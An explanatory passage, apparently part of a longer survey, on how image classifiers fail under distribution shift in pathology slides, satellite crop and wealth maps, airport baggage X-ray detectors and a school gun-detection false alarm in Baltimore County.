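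This result doesn't establish that the network carried over a spurious cue, because stain colors the tumor as well as its surroundings. A network that had learned the darkness of tumor nuclei at three hospitals could fail at a fourth because the nuclei there are paler, which would be a change in the appearance of the tumor itself. Normalization would fix that failure as well as one caused by a spurious cue.

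Models pretrained on large collections of slides have since closed most of the gap. Wizwand's *Tile-level classification on WILDS (test)* lists accuracies of 97.1% and 97.0% for the models Phikon and Virchow, respectively.

### Whether pretraining removes the signature

Phikon and Virchow are pathology foundation models. Like the radar model SARATR-X, they learn from large numbers of unlabeled images. They turn each patch into an embedding, which is a list of numbers. For each task, developers train a small classifier on the embeddings.

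de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested whether embeddings reflect the disease more than the hospital. They took 2,000 patches from the Cancer Genome Atlas, covering five cancers and five medical centers, and found the 50 patches with the most similar embeddings to each one. Their robustness index is the number of these neighbors with the same cancer type, divided by the number from the same center. Of the ten foundation models, only Virchow2 scored above 1, at 1.2.

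Neighbors that share both the cancer and the center count on both sides of that ratio, though they don't show which of the two made the embeddings similar. Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology*, introduced a benchmark, PathoROB, whose index leaves them out:

robustness index = SO / (SO + OS)

SO is the number of neighbors with the same tissue class from other centers, and OS is the number with another class from the same center. The index runs from 0 to 1, and a value of 0.5 means the two kinds of neighbor are equally common. Kömen and colleagues tested 20 models on data from 34 centers and found shortcomings in all of them. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) gives the range of scores as 0.463 to 0.877 and notes that models with more training data tended to score higher.

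The averages hide large differences between datasets. The table combines de Jong and colleagues' ratios with PathoROB scores from Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*:

| Model | de Jong's ratio | PathoROB, Cancer Genome Atlas | PathoROB, Camelyon | PathoROB, esophageal cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow2 | 1.2 | 0.822 | 0.799 | 0.954 |
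| UNI2-h | 0.93 | 0.803 | 0.544 | 0.923 |
| Phikon | 0.84 | 0.623 | 0.011 | 0.795 |
| Phikon-v2 | 0.74 | 0.619 | 0.019 | 0.768 |

Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, found that the Camelyon scores used only 10% to 46% of patches, depending on the model. The other patches didn't count because each of their nearest neighbors shared both their tissue class and their center, or neither. The paper proposed a measure that covers every patch by searching farther out for the five nearest neighbors of the same class from other centers and the five nearest of a different class from the same center, then comparing their distances. This measure ranked the models in nearly the same order. Even with Virchow2, 12.9% of patches were no closer to the same class from other centers than to a different class from their own center.

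Further training can weaken the signature considerably. Filiot and colleagues at the company Waiv raised the average PathoROB score of ten models from 0.72 to 0.87. They did not publish their method, but *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) describes an open one. The method trains a model to match images of the same spot of tissue across different stains and scanners, and to tell that spot from others. It raised the scores of all seven models tested, most of them to about 0.9. Those gains may be slightly inflated because PathoROB scores also determined when to stop training, but the models also got better at classifying tumors in a separate collection.

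### Recognizing a laboratory and relying on it

Phikon's results seem contradictory. Its PathoROB score on Camelyon is close to zero, and Grisi and colleagues could identify the hospital almost perfectly from Phikon's embeddings. Yet a classifier built on Phikon was right 97.1% of the time at a hospital that was not in the classifier's training data.

The two results are compatible because an embedding can contain information about both the hospital and the tumor. The classifier weights each number in the embedding, and it can largely ignore the numbers that reveal the hospital if they don't help predict the label in training. But if most tumor patches come from one hospital, using those numbers can reduce its training error. A high score for recognizing the hospital therefore shows that a shortcut is available, but not that a diagnosis depends on it.

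Grisi and colleagues tested how much models rely on hospital signatures by training simple classifiers on sets of patches with increasingly strong correlations between hospital and label. Models whose embeddings reflected tissue more than hospital lost less accuracy. The rank correlation between their measure of this balance and the accuracy loss was 0.88 to 0.93 at the hospitals used in training and 0.64 to 0.85 elsewhere. A strong hospital signature therefore makes a model more vulnerable, but the accuracy loss occurred because the experiment tied the hospital to the label. In an example from the PathoROB study described by the Berlin research institute BIFOLD, a model classified a clearly malignant patch as normal with high confidence because the patch came from a hospital that the model had associated with healthy tissue.

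de Jong and colleagues doubt that a classifier can ignore the hospital completely. Hospitals treat different patients, so the features that reveal the hospital probably overlap with those that reveal the disease. They also examined the errors of a classifier that gives each patch the most common label among its neighbors. When it confused breast and colon cancer, the misleading neighbors came from the patch's own center far more often than the 20% expected by chance. For Phikon-v2, the figure was above 95% for the closest ones. That classifier uses the whole embedding, however, and can't learn to ignore part of it.

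A test closer to actual use changes the stain and checks whether the diagnosis changes. *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation in computational pathology models* (Schoenpflug, van den Berg and colleagues, 2026) describes how to do this by simulating measured staining differences on existing slides.

### Sarcomas stained at many hospitals

Chai and colleagues' main experiment measured diagnoses directly. They trained classifiers to distinguish 14 kinds of soft-tissue tumor, including sarcomas and conditions that resemble them, on 835 slides stained at one London hospital and scanned on one type of machine. They then tested them on 280 more slides from that hospital and on 813 slides stained at many institutions. The table gives the accuracy, averaged over the 14 diagnoses, for five foundation models and an older kind of network, ResNet50:

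| Model | One hospital | Many institutions |
|---|---|---|
| TITAN | 93.2% | 86.9% |
| Virchow | 92.1% | 85.9% |
| UNI-v2 | 93.9% | 84.2% |
| CONCH-v1.5 | 91.1% | 73.7% |
| Path Foundation | 91.1% | 73.6% |
| ResNet50 | 82.1% | 46.6% |

The best models lost 6 to 10 percentage points, far less than ResNet50. A link between laboratory and diagnosis can't explain these losses, because every training slide came from the same laboratory. The scanner type was also the same in both tests. Differences in staining probably changed how the tumors looked, but the two tests also used slides from different patients, and some cases may have been harder.

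Adding 121 slides from the multi-institution collection to the training set closed much of the gap for UNI-v2, CONCH-v1.5, Path Foundation and ResNet50. The gains for TITAN and Virchow, whose gaps were smaller, were not statistically significant. The added slides came from the same collection as the test slides, so the result is most relevant to developers who can obtain slides from the hospitals where the model will be used.

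To isolate the effect of scanners, Chai and colleagues scanned one set of slides on three machines and trained a separate classifier on each version. TITAN and UNI-v2 remained accurate whichever scanner supplied the training images. Virchow did noticeably worse when the training and test scanners differed, although it had been among the most consistent models across laboratories.

Differences other than staining and scanners also matter. Hua and Zhou (2026), in *Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification*, trained classifiers to cope with simulated differences in stain, and the best of those built on an ordinary image network reached an average AUC of 0.906 on stains absent from training. On images of 150 patients from other institutions, every method they tried fell to chance. They attribute this mainly to scale, because the new images had a different magnification and showed a different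 amount of tissue.

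## Satellite maps of crops, land use and wealth

Developers divide a satellite image, like a tissue slide, into many training examples. If a program labels every pixel as corn, forest or water, a single image can supply more than 100,000 examples, all from the same place.

Satellites photograph the whole world, but people have labeled only parts of it. Labeling a field requires finding out what grows there, and governments mostly organize that work within their own borders. *Transferability and operational reliability of a Prithvi crop classification foundation model* (Kolluru, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of more than sixty regional crop maps, whose categories are largely incompatible. Labels for tree species come mainly from national forest inventories. *Spatial Generalization of Satellite Image Time Series Foundation Models* (Brood, Dumeur and colleagues, 2026) explains that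 these inventories require costly field campaigns, which each country repeats only every few years and by its own rules. Developers therefore tend to train a model where the records are good and use it where they are missing.

### Neighboring pixels

Two neighboring pixels in a wheat field look almost the same and have the same label. If a random split puts one in the training set and the other in the test set, a model can classify the test pixel correctly by memorizing that field. The near-identical radar images in ATRNet-STAR's random split create the same problem.

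Young (2026), in *How Many Independent Samples Does a Satellite Image Contain?*, calculated that such repetition leaves an image of n × n pixels with roughly n²/r² independent samples instead of n², if pixels resemble each other over a distance of r pixels. The pixels within each r × r square mostly repeat each other, so each square counts as about one sample. Young proved that no learning method can beat this rate on every image of this kind, apart from a factor that grows slowly with the size of the image.

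Young then analyzed 43 image tiles from seven parts of the United States, taken by three types of satellite. Young estimated how many independent samples each test area was equivalent to by repeatedly resampling it in whole blocks and measuring how much a classifier's error rate varied. Each test area contained 112,000 to 158,000 pixels but was equivalent to only 91 to 11,915 independent samples.

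One tile in Georgia had 112,440 test pixels, equivalent to 91 independent samples. If a classifier labeled 90% of the pixels correctly, the margin of error would be about 0.2 percentage points if every pixel were treated as independent, but about 6 points with 91 samples.

A random split can also make accuracy look too high. In Young's simulations, a classifier that could memorize local patterns had an error rate up to 2.8 percentage points lower on a random test split than on new images of the same kind. This advantage disappeared once the test pixels were farther than about r from the training area.

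The remedy is to hold out whole blocks of land, with a wide enough gap between them and the training area. But blocks from the same landscape still share its climate, crops and farming habits, so this only improves the estimate of internal accuracy. Measuring external accuracy requires labeled images from somewhere else.

### Land use around the world

Functional Map of the World is a collection of satellite images labeled with 62 kinds of building or land use, such as schools and shopping malls. According to *OT on the Map* (2026), the version in WILDS has 523,846 images from 2002 to 2018. Each combination of year and region counts as an environment. Developers train models on 76,863 images from 2002 to 2013, according to *Suitability Filter* (2025), and the main test uses images from 2016 onward. They report both average accuracy and worst-region accuracy, which is the model's accuracy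 in the region where it does worst.

In Koh and colleagues' test, accuracy was 55.3% in the Americas and 32.8% in Africa, where it was lowest. Africa supplies 2% of the training images (1,582) but 12% of the test images, according to *Latent Domain Modeling Improves Robustness to Geographic Shifts* (2025).

The training set includes some African images, so only the years are new in this test. The low score could come from having few African examples, from schools and malls that look different there, or from a different mix of land uses. A model could also have learned a spurious cue, such as a type of sports field that often lies next to American schools. The test measures the gap in accuracy but doesn't isolate the cause. Continents are also crude environments, because places within one continent differ so much. *OT on the Map* uses countries instead.

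Several training methods are designed to make a network rely only on features that work the same way in every environment, but they have hardly helped here. Wizwand's *Satellite Image Classification on FMoW WILDS* lists a worst-region accuracy of 31.3% for standard training and 32.8% for both IRM and CORAL, two well-known examples of these methods. DFR, which retrains only the last layer of a network on more balanced data, has the best listed result, 42.8%. All these entries date from December 2024, so newer models may do better. The small gains from IRM and CORAL could mean that spurious cues are not the main problem, or that the methods fail to remove them.

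Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Chaos Is a LADDER*, start from the idea that no single rule may suit every region. They train a separate classifier for each environment and, in a new place, give more weight to the classifiers from environments whose images are similar in style to the new ones. They report gains on Functional Map of the World in both overall accuracy and accuracy averaged over groups, so information about the region can improve predictions as well as harm them.

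### Crops and the growing calendar

Many crops look alike in a single satellite image, so classifiers compare images from different times of year. In Illinois, winter wheat is green in spring and ripe by early summer, while corn fields are mostly bare in early spring and green in July. A model trained there can learn to label fields that turn green in July as corn. That cue fails in Argentina, where July is in winter. Even within one hemisphere, a warmer climate or a different planting date can shift the season by weeks.

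A crop's growth pattern is a core feature, but its link to particular dates is a spurious cue. The two are hard to separate in practice because a crop also looks different at each stage of growth. When a classifier fails because the growing dates have changed, the failure is therefore partly carryover of the spurious cue and partly a result of the crop's changed appearance.

Kolluru and colleagues tested a crop classifier as an ordinary user would, without retraining it. It is based on Prithvi-EO-2.0, a 600-million-parameter foundation model from NASA and IBM. Its developers pretrained it on satellite images from around the world, then adapted it with about 5,000 labeled samples from the United States. The classifier takes three images of an area from different dates and assigns each pixel to one of 13 classes, such as corn, winter wheat or forest. It receives no dates or coordinates in this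 setup, so it has to infer the season from the images.

The researchers ran it on 37 areas in 12 countries and compared its output with existing regional maps. The table gives the average accuracy and the macro-F1, which counts every class equally. A class has a high F1 only if the model finds most of its pixels and is usually right when it assigns that class.

| Region | Areas | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
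|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 12 | 64.6% | 33.6 |
| South America | 7 | 55.2% | 18.8 |
| Canada | 9 | 45.7% | 16.2 |
| Europe | 9 | 40.2% | 24.5 |

Distance alone does not explain these results well. Canada is next to the United States, where the training data came from, but it had the lowest macro-F1. Accuracy also varied within the United States, from 84.4% around Kearney, Nebraska, to 45.5% or less in parts of Texas.

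Kolluru and colleagues separated the effect of timing from that of distance by running the model twice on each of eight areas, once with images timed to the local growing season and once with mistimed images from the same year. Accuracy fell in all eight, from an average of 63% to 36%. At Urbana, Illinois, it fell from 76.1% to 10.2%. Distance cannot explain these losses because both runs covered the same place. The model's reported confidence often stayed high, so users would have had little warning.

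The pattern of errors is also consistent with timing as the cause. With mistimed images, the F1 for crops fell to between 12% and 19% of its earlier value, while classes such as open water and developed land kept between 66% and 93% of theirs. Water looks similar in most seasons, but telling crops apart requires images that show how they change. Even within the growing season, accuracy averaged 48.9% when the images were about 15 days apart, compared with 59.7% when they were about 75 days apart.

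Kolluru and colleagues conclude that much of the decline across continents reflects a calendar mismatch rather than distance. Their main argument is that mistiming lowers performance about as much as moving the model abroad. Mistiming lowered it by an average of 27 percentage points in the eight areas, while the gap between the United States and Europe was 24 points.

This shows only that the calendar could explain the decline. The images of some South American areas look mistimed. Those of Porto Alegre in Brazil, for example, run from February to August, well into the southern winter. But most of the European images run from spring to autumn, like the American ones. With well-timed images, the two European areas among the eight still scored only 43.0% and 56.2%, while three of the four American areas scored between 68.8% and 84.4%. Images taken on the same dates may show crops at different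 stages in Spain and Illinois, so a mismatch in Europe remains plausible, but the experiment does not measure how much it contributed to the decline.

For Canada and South America, the choice of classes matters more than the paper's main conclusion suggests. Merging forest with wetlands, alfalfa with fallow land, and sorghum with "other" raised average accuracy by 19.2 points in Canada and 11.1 in South America, but by only 2.0 in the United States and 4.0 in Europe. Accuracy was then between 65% and 67% everywhere except Europe, where it was 44%. Merging classes can never lower accuracy, and it helps most where the merged classes cover a lot of land. Still, most of the gap outside Europe seems to come from confusion between a few pairs of classes, and one of those pairs, forest and wetlands, has no planting calendar.

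Replacing the day of the year with a measure of accumulated warmth can weaken the link between crops and dates, since crops develop faster in warm weather. Brood and colleagues cite experiments in which this improved accuracy in new regions, although the gain depended on which region supplied the training data.

### Whether pretraining helps

Pathology foundation models closed most of the gap between hospitals on Camelyon17, but results for satellite images are less encouraging. Brood and colleagues tested several foundation models on crops in four European regions (one in Denmark, one in Austria and two in France) and on trees in France, Germany and Poland. They left each model unchanged, trained a simple classifier on its output in one region and applied the classifier to the others.

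The average F1 for crops was 85 in the training region and 60 elsewhere. For trees, it fell from 78 to 43. These averages exclude one weak model and the classes that were already hard to recognize in the training region. The crop score in the training region may be slightly too high, because Brood and colleagues randomly split neighboring patches only 640 meters wide. In Young's images from the same type of satellite, pixels resembled each other over distances of about 180 to 1,000 meters. But the bias in Young's simulations was far too small to explain a 25-point drop.

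For crops, the loss grew with the distance between regions. Brood and colleagues suspect that the cause is differences in the timing of crop growth, which depends on climate, but they did not vary the timing separately and compared only six pairs of regions. Some mistakes looked like ones that classifiers also made in their home region, but less often. A classifier trained in Denmark mistook 11% of Danish winter barley for winter wheat, and one trained in Austria did so almost three times as often. The Austrian classifier also mistook Danish barley for triticale, another cereal, which could partly be because triticale was more common in its training data.

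For trees, differences in the labels add to the problem. The French data cover stands of a single species, while the German and Polish labels give the most common species in a stand that may be mixed. But even between Germany and Poland, which use similar labels, the classes that a classifier could recognize in the country where it was trained lost between 7 and 28 points in the other.

Brood and colleagues also built their own foundation model, called SEMIS, in several versions. One received climate data, such as temperature and rainfall, as an extra input. Another had to predict the climate from the images during pretraining but did not receive climate data afterward. The average macro-F1 scores, including the hard classes, were:

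| Use of climate data | Trees, internal | Trees, external | Crops, internal | Crops, external |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 41.4 | 78.2 | 48.9 |
| Extra input | 79.9 | 37.2 | 80.4 | 46.1 |
| Predicted in pretraining | 75.0 | 43.1 | 77.1 | 51.5 |

Adding climate data as an input raised the internal scores and lowered the external ones. Widening the gap in pneumonia rates between hospitals had a similar effect on the X-ray networks. Brood and colleagues suggest that the classifier learned relations between climate and vegetation that did not hold in other regions. This is good evidence for a carried cue, because the researchers compared results with and without one specific source of information. However, the effect on crop classification is small, and the comparison does not show how much a model without climate data relies on similar clues in the images.

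Pretraining had mixed effects. The version of SEMIS without climate data scored 9.4 points higher on trees in new regions than a network of the same design trained from scratch, but 7.2 points lower on crops. Labels were much scarcer for trees, which may explain the difference. Gordon, Belongie and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *MMEarth-Bench* that pretraining tends to make models more robust when training data are limited.

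*EarthShift* (Doerksen and Kerner, 2026) compared more models and more kinds of change, testing eight Earth-observation foundation models on 11 tasks with pairs of datasets that differed in location, period, sensor or other respects. Performance was consistently about 20% worse on the unfamiliar data, regardless of a model's size, design or training method. The models were about as robust as general image models or models trained only on the task. So pretraining on satellite images does not seem to give the expected advantage in new places.

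EarthShift measures drops in performance without isolating their causes. *RSPDBench* (2026) notes that such benchmarks usually change several things at once, which makes it hard to attribute a failure to any one of them. Better models can reduce these drops. In Kolluru and colleagues' test, Prithvi-EO-2.0 was more accurate than its smaller predecessor in every region, by 5.5 points in the United States and 10.5 in Europe.

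### Wealth and how built-up a place looks

Household surveys are expensive, so researchers also train models to estimate wealth from satellite images. In most countries, towns are richer on average than the countryside. A model can therefore do fairly well by measuring how built-up a place looks, from its roads, roofs and lights at night.

A wealth map can look useful even if it only separates towns from villages. In an invented example, half of the surveyed places are towns and half are villages. Towns average 2 points more than villages on a wealth scale, and the standard deviation within each group is 1 point. A map that gives every town the same high value and every village the same low value has a correlation of 1/√2, or about 0.71, with true wealth. But it doesn't distinguish rich towns from poor ones, or rich villages from poor ones, so it wouldn't help an aid agency choose among villages.

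PovertyMap, another dataset in WILDS, tests for this weakness. It has 19,669 labeled images from 23 African countries, from which a model must estimate an index of household assets. Evaluators hold out whole countries for testing. They calculate the correlation between estimated and actual wealth separately for urban and rural places, then report the lower correlation. The map in the invented example would fail because its estimates don't vary within either group.

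*Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2021) added unlabeled images to this and other WILDS datasets. The lower of the two correlations was 0.72 in countries used for training and 0.53 in new ones, though these figures may come from different training methods. They correspond to about 52% and 28% of the variation in wealth. The models therefore learned more than the difference between town and country, but much of what they learned was less useful in new countries.

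The drop has several possible causes. A metal roof might indicate wealth in one country and be common among the poor in another, which would make it a spurious cue. Houses may also look different across countries, or the surveys may be less accurate in some of them. Evaluating urban and rural places separately rules out the possibility that a model only tells the two apart, but it does not show which features the model uses instead. Altering only the roofs in the images would show whether the model relies on them.

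The choice of accuracy measure also matters when researchers test a model on held-out countries. A model that ranks every place correctly but overestimates the wealth of each one still has a perfect rank correlation. R², another common measure, penalizes that error and falls below zero if the estimates are worse than using the country's own average everywhere.

According to gentic.news, *Do Foundation Model Embeddings Improve Cross-Country Crop Yield Generalisation?* tested maize yield predictions using 6,404 field observations from five African countries. With random splits within a country, the models had moderate R² values. When the researchers held out a whole country, all nine combinations of image features and prediction methods had a negative R², and the best was −0.027. The researchers attributed this mainly to differences in yield distributions rather than to the foundation model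 features. R² can fall sharply when yields are higher in one country than in another, even if the images contain no misleading cue.

### Damaged buildings

A model that maps damaged buildings usually has to work on a disaster that happened after it was trained, and the surroundings could easily mislead it. For instance, water around a house suggests damage after a flood, but there may be no water after an earthquake. The damage itself also looks different, because a flooded house can keep its roof while an earthquake may flatten the whole building.

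QCRI's *Introducing RWDS* presents datasets for testing object detectors across climate zones, regions and types of disaster. These tests can show whether a detector performs worse in a new setting, but not whether it relied on a cue such as water.

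## Luggage scanners and gun detectors

Weapons are so rare at airport checkpoints that developers can't wait for real examples. The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) caught 4,432 guns in carry-on bags in 2019, or roughly one per 225,000 passengers. Developers therefore pack weapons into test bags and scan them to get positive examples, and they take a huge number of negative examples from passengers' bags. Because the two kinds of bag come from different places, a network can learn to tell the places apart instead of finding the weapon.

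Baggage scanners typically send X-rays at two energies through a bag and compare how much of each gets through. The machine uses this comparison to estimate what the contents are made of and colors the image by material. Because X-rays pass through most objects, the contents overlap in the image, and a knife may appear as a thin shape across a laptop.

### A perfect score on real bags

*Background Adaptive Faster R-CNN for Semi-Supervised Convolutional Object Detection of Threats* (Sigman, Spell and colleagues, 2020) describes this problem in work that Duke University did for the TSA. Contractors packed guns, knives, blunt objects and containers of liquid, aerosol or gel into realistic bags and scanned them on laboratory prototypes. Every staged bag held a threat, labeled with its type and location. The researchers also had unlabeled scans of real bags from working checkpoints, which they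 assumed contained no threats. This is reasonable for guns, since at the 2019 rate 100,000 bags would contain less than one detected gun on average, but forgotten bottles of liquid are presumably much more common.

Their detector, Faster R-CNN, first proposes boxes that might contain an object, then classifies the contents of each box as a kind of threat or as background. The researchers tried adding the real bags to the training data and treating everything in them as background, hoping that more examples of the harmless things people carry would reduce false alarms.

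The detector then raised no false alarms on real test bags, while it still made the expected errors on staged ones. Real luggage is cluttered, and some harmless objects look like weapons, so a detector that judges objects by their shape and material should sometimes confuse the two, especially if it still makes mistakes on staged bags. The result could have passed for a success because the goal was few false alarms on real bags.

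A much simpler rule, reporting nothing whenever the image comes from a checkpoint, would also give a perfect score. Neither training nor testing penalized this rule, because no real bag in either had a labeled threat. At a checkpoint every bag is real, so a detector that followed the rule would miss every weapon. The COVID-19 detectors trained on sick and healthy patients from different sources had a similar flaw, but a test on another dataset exposed it, which the test here could not do.

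Sigman and colleagues concluded that the detector could recognize the source of an image and suppress its detections. That is the most likely explanation, but the evidence is indirect, because they do not report the detector missing a threat placed in a real bag. The detector may only have become less likely to flag objects in real bags, in which case it might still detect an obvious gun.

Threat image projection, which digitally adds a weapon to a scan of a bag, could show whether a detector's success depends on the source of the bags. Researchers could add the same gun to scans of staged bags and real ones. If the detector found the gun only in the staged bags, the bags' source would explain the difference. Researchers would need to use projection for both groups, since the editing may leave traces in the scans.

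Sigman and colleagues suggested three differences, all unrelated to weapons, that could reveal an image's source. The edges of an image contain noise from the way the machine reconstructs it. Each laboratory prototype may leave its own signature. And bags at a busy checkpoint follow each other closely on the belt, which doesn't happen in staged scans. They did not test which of these differences the detector used.

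Simple training adjustments don't solve the problem. Giving real bags less weight keeps them from outweighing the staged threats, but also makes them less useful. Another common method concentrates training on the background examples that are hardest for the detector, but it assumes all the images come from the same source.

### Matching only the backgrounds

To make an image's source harder for the detector to recognize, the Duke researchers added two small networks, called discriminators. These are trained to distinguish staged images from real ones using the detector's internal features, which are the numbers it computes from an image. One discriminator uses the features of each proposed box, and the other uses the features at each point in the image. During training, the detector learns both to find threats and to compute features that make the discriminators fail. If the discriminators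 can't identify the source from these features, the detector should have difficulty using it too.

Applying this to whole images would leave the detector unable to find threats. All the staged images contain a threat and none of the real ones are supposed to, so the presence of a threat distinguishes the two sources. The detector could make them look alike only by removing information about threats from its features.

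The researchers therefore compared only the backgrounds. Let h be the features and c the content they represent, which is either background or a kind of threat. If each kind of content produced the same features in both sources, the features of real bags would be a mixture of the staged ones, weighted by how common each kind of content is in real bags:

p_real(h) = Σ_c p_staged(h | c) · p_real(c)

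If real bags contain no threats, then p_real(c) is 1 for background and 0 for everything else. All but one term disappears:

p_real(h) = p_staged(h | background)

The discriminators push the detector toward features that satisfy this equation. For the first discriminator, the researchers kept only staged boxes whose overlap with any labeled threat was below 0.01, measured as the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. For the second, they masked the features inside each threat's box. They also penalized disagreement between the two discriminators about each image's source.

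The tests used data from two scanner vendors. For training, Dataset A had more than 6,000 staged images and 35,000 real ones, and Dataset B had more than 19,000 staged images and 70,000 real ones. The table gives the average precision on staged test images, on a scale from 0 to 1. The ordinary detector appears to have been trained only on staged bags.

| Threat | A, ordinary | A, backgrounds matched | B, ordinary | B, backgrounds matched |
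|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guns | 0.931 | 0.955 | 0.985 | 0.986 |
| Knives | 0.832 | 0.839 | 0.894 | 0.914 |
| Blunt objects | 0.989 | 0.992 | 0.977 | 0.982 |
| Liquids, aerosols and gels | 0.980 | 0.978 | 0.936 | 0.951 |

Seven of the eight scores rose, by at most 0.024, so the method did not harm detection on staged bags and may have helped a little. But the original problem concerned real bags. Sigman and colleagues used 500 real images per dataset to estimate false alarms, then withheld the results because of national security concerns. Even those results could not show whether the detector would find a weapon in a real bag, since the real bags were assumed to contain none. The table also leaves out the detector with the perfect score, so there is no published evidence that matching the backgrounds fixed it.

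Other developers could easily make the same mistake. *STING-BEE* (Velayudhan, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) lists 14 datasets of baggage X-rays, nine of which have no harmless bags. If a developer trains on one of those nine and adds harmless bags from another collection, the threats and the harmless bags will again come from different sources.

### Moving a detector to another scanner

A detector can also fail on a new scanner even when an image's source is unrelated to whether the bag holds a threat. Scanners differ in X-ray energy, viewing angle, resolution and color scheme, so the same gun looks different in each.

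An early test found little loss from changing scanners. Gaus, Bhowmik and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Transferability and Adversarial Discrimination of Convolutional Neural Networks*, used staged cabin bags from a Smiths Detection machine and bags from metro stations scanned by a Nuctech machine. All the images they used contained a threat. The best of their three detectors, a version of Faster R-CNN, had these average precisions:

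| Trained on | Tested on | Guns | Knives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smiths | Smiths | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| Nuctech | Smiths | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| Nuctech | Nuctech | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Smiths | Nuctech | 0.89 | 0.80 |

The fairest comparison is between rows with the same test images. On the Nuctech images, training on the other scanner lowered the score by 0.02 for guns and 0.01 for knives. On the Smiths images, it improved the results. Scores fell more for the other two detectors. For knives in the Smiths images, training on Nuctech rather than Smiths data lowered RetinaNet's score from 0.73 to 0.66 and Mask R-CNN's from 0.80 to 0.72.

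Gaus and colleagues attributed the low knife scores to differences between the training and test images. Knives in the training images mostly lay on or under electronics, while the test images had knives of very different shapes against varied backgrounds. The electronics could have served as a context cue, but the experiment doesn't separate their effect from that of the unfamiliar shapes. Scanning the same knife on a laptop and then among clothes, with the same machine, would show whether the electronics affect detection.

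Later results were much worse. Velayudhan and colleagues created STCray, a dataset of 46,642 scans, by placing threats at many positions and angles and hiding them behind other objects. They trained four detectors on it and tested them on two other collections, including the one that supplied Gaus and colleagues' metro images. Accuracy was between 1.3% and 4.4% when a correct answer required an overlap of at least 0.5 between the predicted and true boxes, and between 4.5% and 8.6% when the required overlap was 0.25.

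The researchers' own model, STING-BEE, which combines images with text, scored 8.7% and 21.5%. The comparison may favor STING-BEE, because the paper also lists these two figures as the model's overall scores on a group of tasks, and in some of those tasks the model was told which object to look for.

Velayudhan and colleagues say the test measures both scanner differences and variation within each kind of threat, but they don't separate the two. The paper also doesn't report how the four detectors did on STCray's own test images, so we can't tell how much worse they did on the two test collections. One of those collections emphasizes deliberately hidden items, which could be hard to detect whichever scanner's images a detector was trained on. The figures therefore don't contradict the earlier result, which used a different measure and covered only guns and knives.

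The EDS dataset, designed for studying this problem, has 14,219 scans in three parts, with the same ten kinds of object in each. Heidari, Wang and Zuo (2025), in *ALDI-RAY*, trained detectors on one part and tested them on another, with and without ALDI++, a method that adapts the detector using unlabeled images from the new part. In ALDI++, one copy of the detector, the teacher, labels lightly altered versions of the new images. Another copy, the student, learns to give the same answers on heavily altered versions, while still training on the labeled images from the old part. The teacher is a running average of the student, so both improve together.

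The scores below are mean average precision, on a scale from 0 to 100. The first two score columns use an older image network, VGG-16, and the last uses a newer one, ViTDet.

| Trained on | Tested on | Not adapted | ALDI++ | ALDI++, newer network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part 1 | Part 2 | 30.9 | 47.7 | 61.5 |
| Part 1 | Part 3 | 42.0 | 59.7 | 76.1 |
| Part 2 | Part 1 | 35.2 | 52.7 | 68.9 |
| Part 2 | Part 3 | 45.8 | 61.1 | 79.4 |
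| Part 3 | Part 1 | 46.1 | 64.5 | 77.3 |
| Part 3 | Part 2 | 41.1 | 52.6 | 71.9 |
| Average | | 40.2 | 56.4 | 72.5 |

The choice of training data matters. On Part 1's images, the unadapted detector scored 46.1 after training on Part 3 but only 35.2 after training on Part 2. Both scores are on the same test images, so the difficulty of those images can't explain the gap.

The size of the improvement from ALDI++ is less certain. The paper's scores for each kind of object average 49.6 without adaptation and 62.0 with it, instead of 40.2 and 56.4, so the gain is about 12 or 16 points, depending on which figures are right. Heidari and colleagues don't report the newer network's scores without adaptation, so its higher scores could come mostly from the network itself. They also give no scores for training and testing on the same part, which would show how much of the loss adaptation recovers.

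ALDI++ leaves out the discriminators that match features between sources, because training was more stable without them and accuracy hardly changed. The Duke researchers had a different problem, because in their data an image's source predicted whether it contained a threat. In EDS, every image contains at least one of the ten kinds of object, so recognizing the machine can't help a detector decide whether to report something. At most, it could help the detector guess which kinds are more likely.

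Most of the loss between parts of EDS is therefore probably due to appearance, but the parts also come from different periods, when people may have packed different things. None of these studies scanned the same bags on both machines, as pathologists have done with tissue slides, or repacked the same threat among different objects, so they can't separate the scanner's effect from that of the surrounding objects.

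### A bag of chips near Baltimore

Schools have bought weapon detectors that use cameras or radio waves instead of X-rays. Omnilert, a company in Virginia, sells software that searches for guns in video from ordinary security cameras. If the software finds a likely gun, the company's staff review the alert before sending it to the school. According to *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026), Baltimore County Public Schools introduced the system in 2023 and had it in all 165 schools by spring 2024.

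On October 20, 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was eating Doritos with three friends outside Kenwood High School after football practice. A timeline from Baltimore County Public Schools (2025) puts Omnilert's gun alert at 7:04 p.m. By 7:06, school safety officials and a police representative had reviewed and canceled it. At 7:17 the principal, who had not noticed the cancellation, reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct. The first police officer arrived at 7:23. According to the students' later lawsuit, described in Simpson's *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (2026), eight officers ran toward them, several with guns drawn, then handcuffed and searched all four and found no weapons.

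Maryland's Inspector General for Education reported on its investigation in November 2025. According to the report, as quoted in the Baltimore Banner, the system perceived a threat from the movement, position and angle of Allen's hand holding an unidentified item that stuck out slightly beyond his fingers, rather than from the chip bag alone. Matthews adds that the object's reflective properties contributed. A company spokesperson also blamed the lighting on the bag and other problems with the image.

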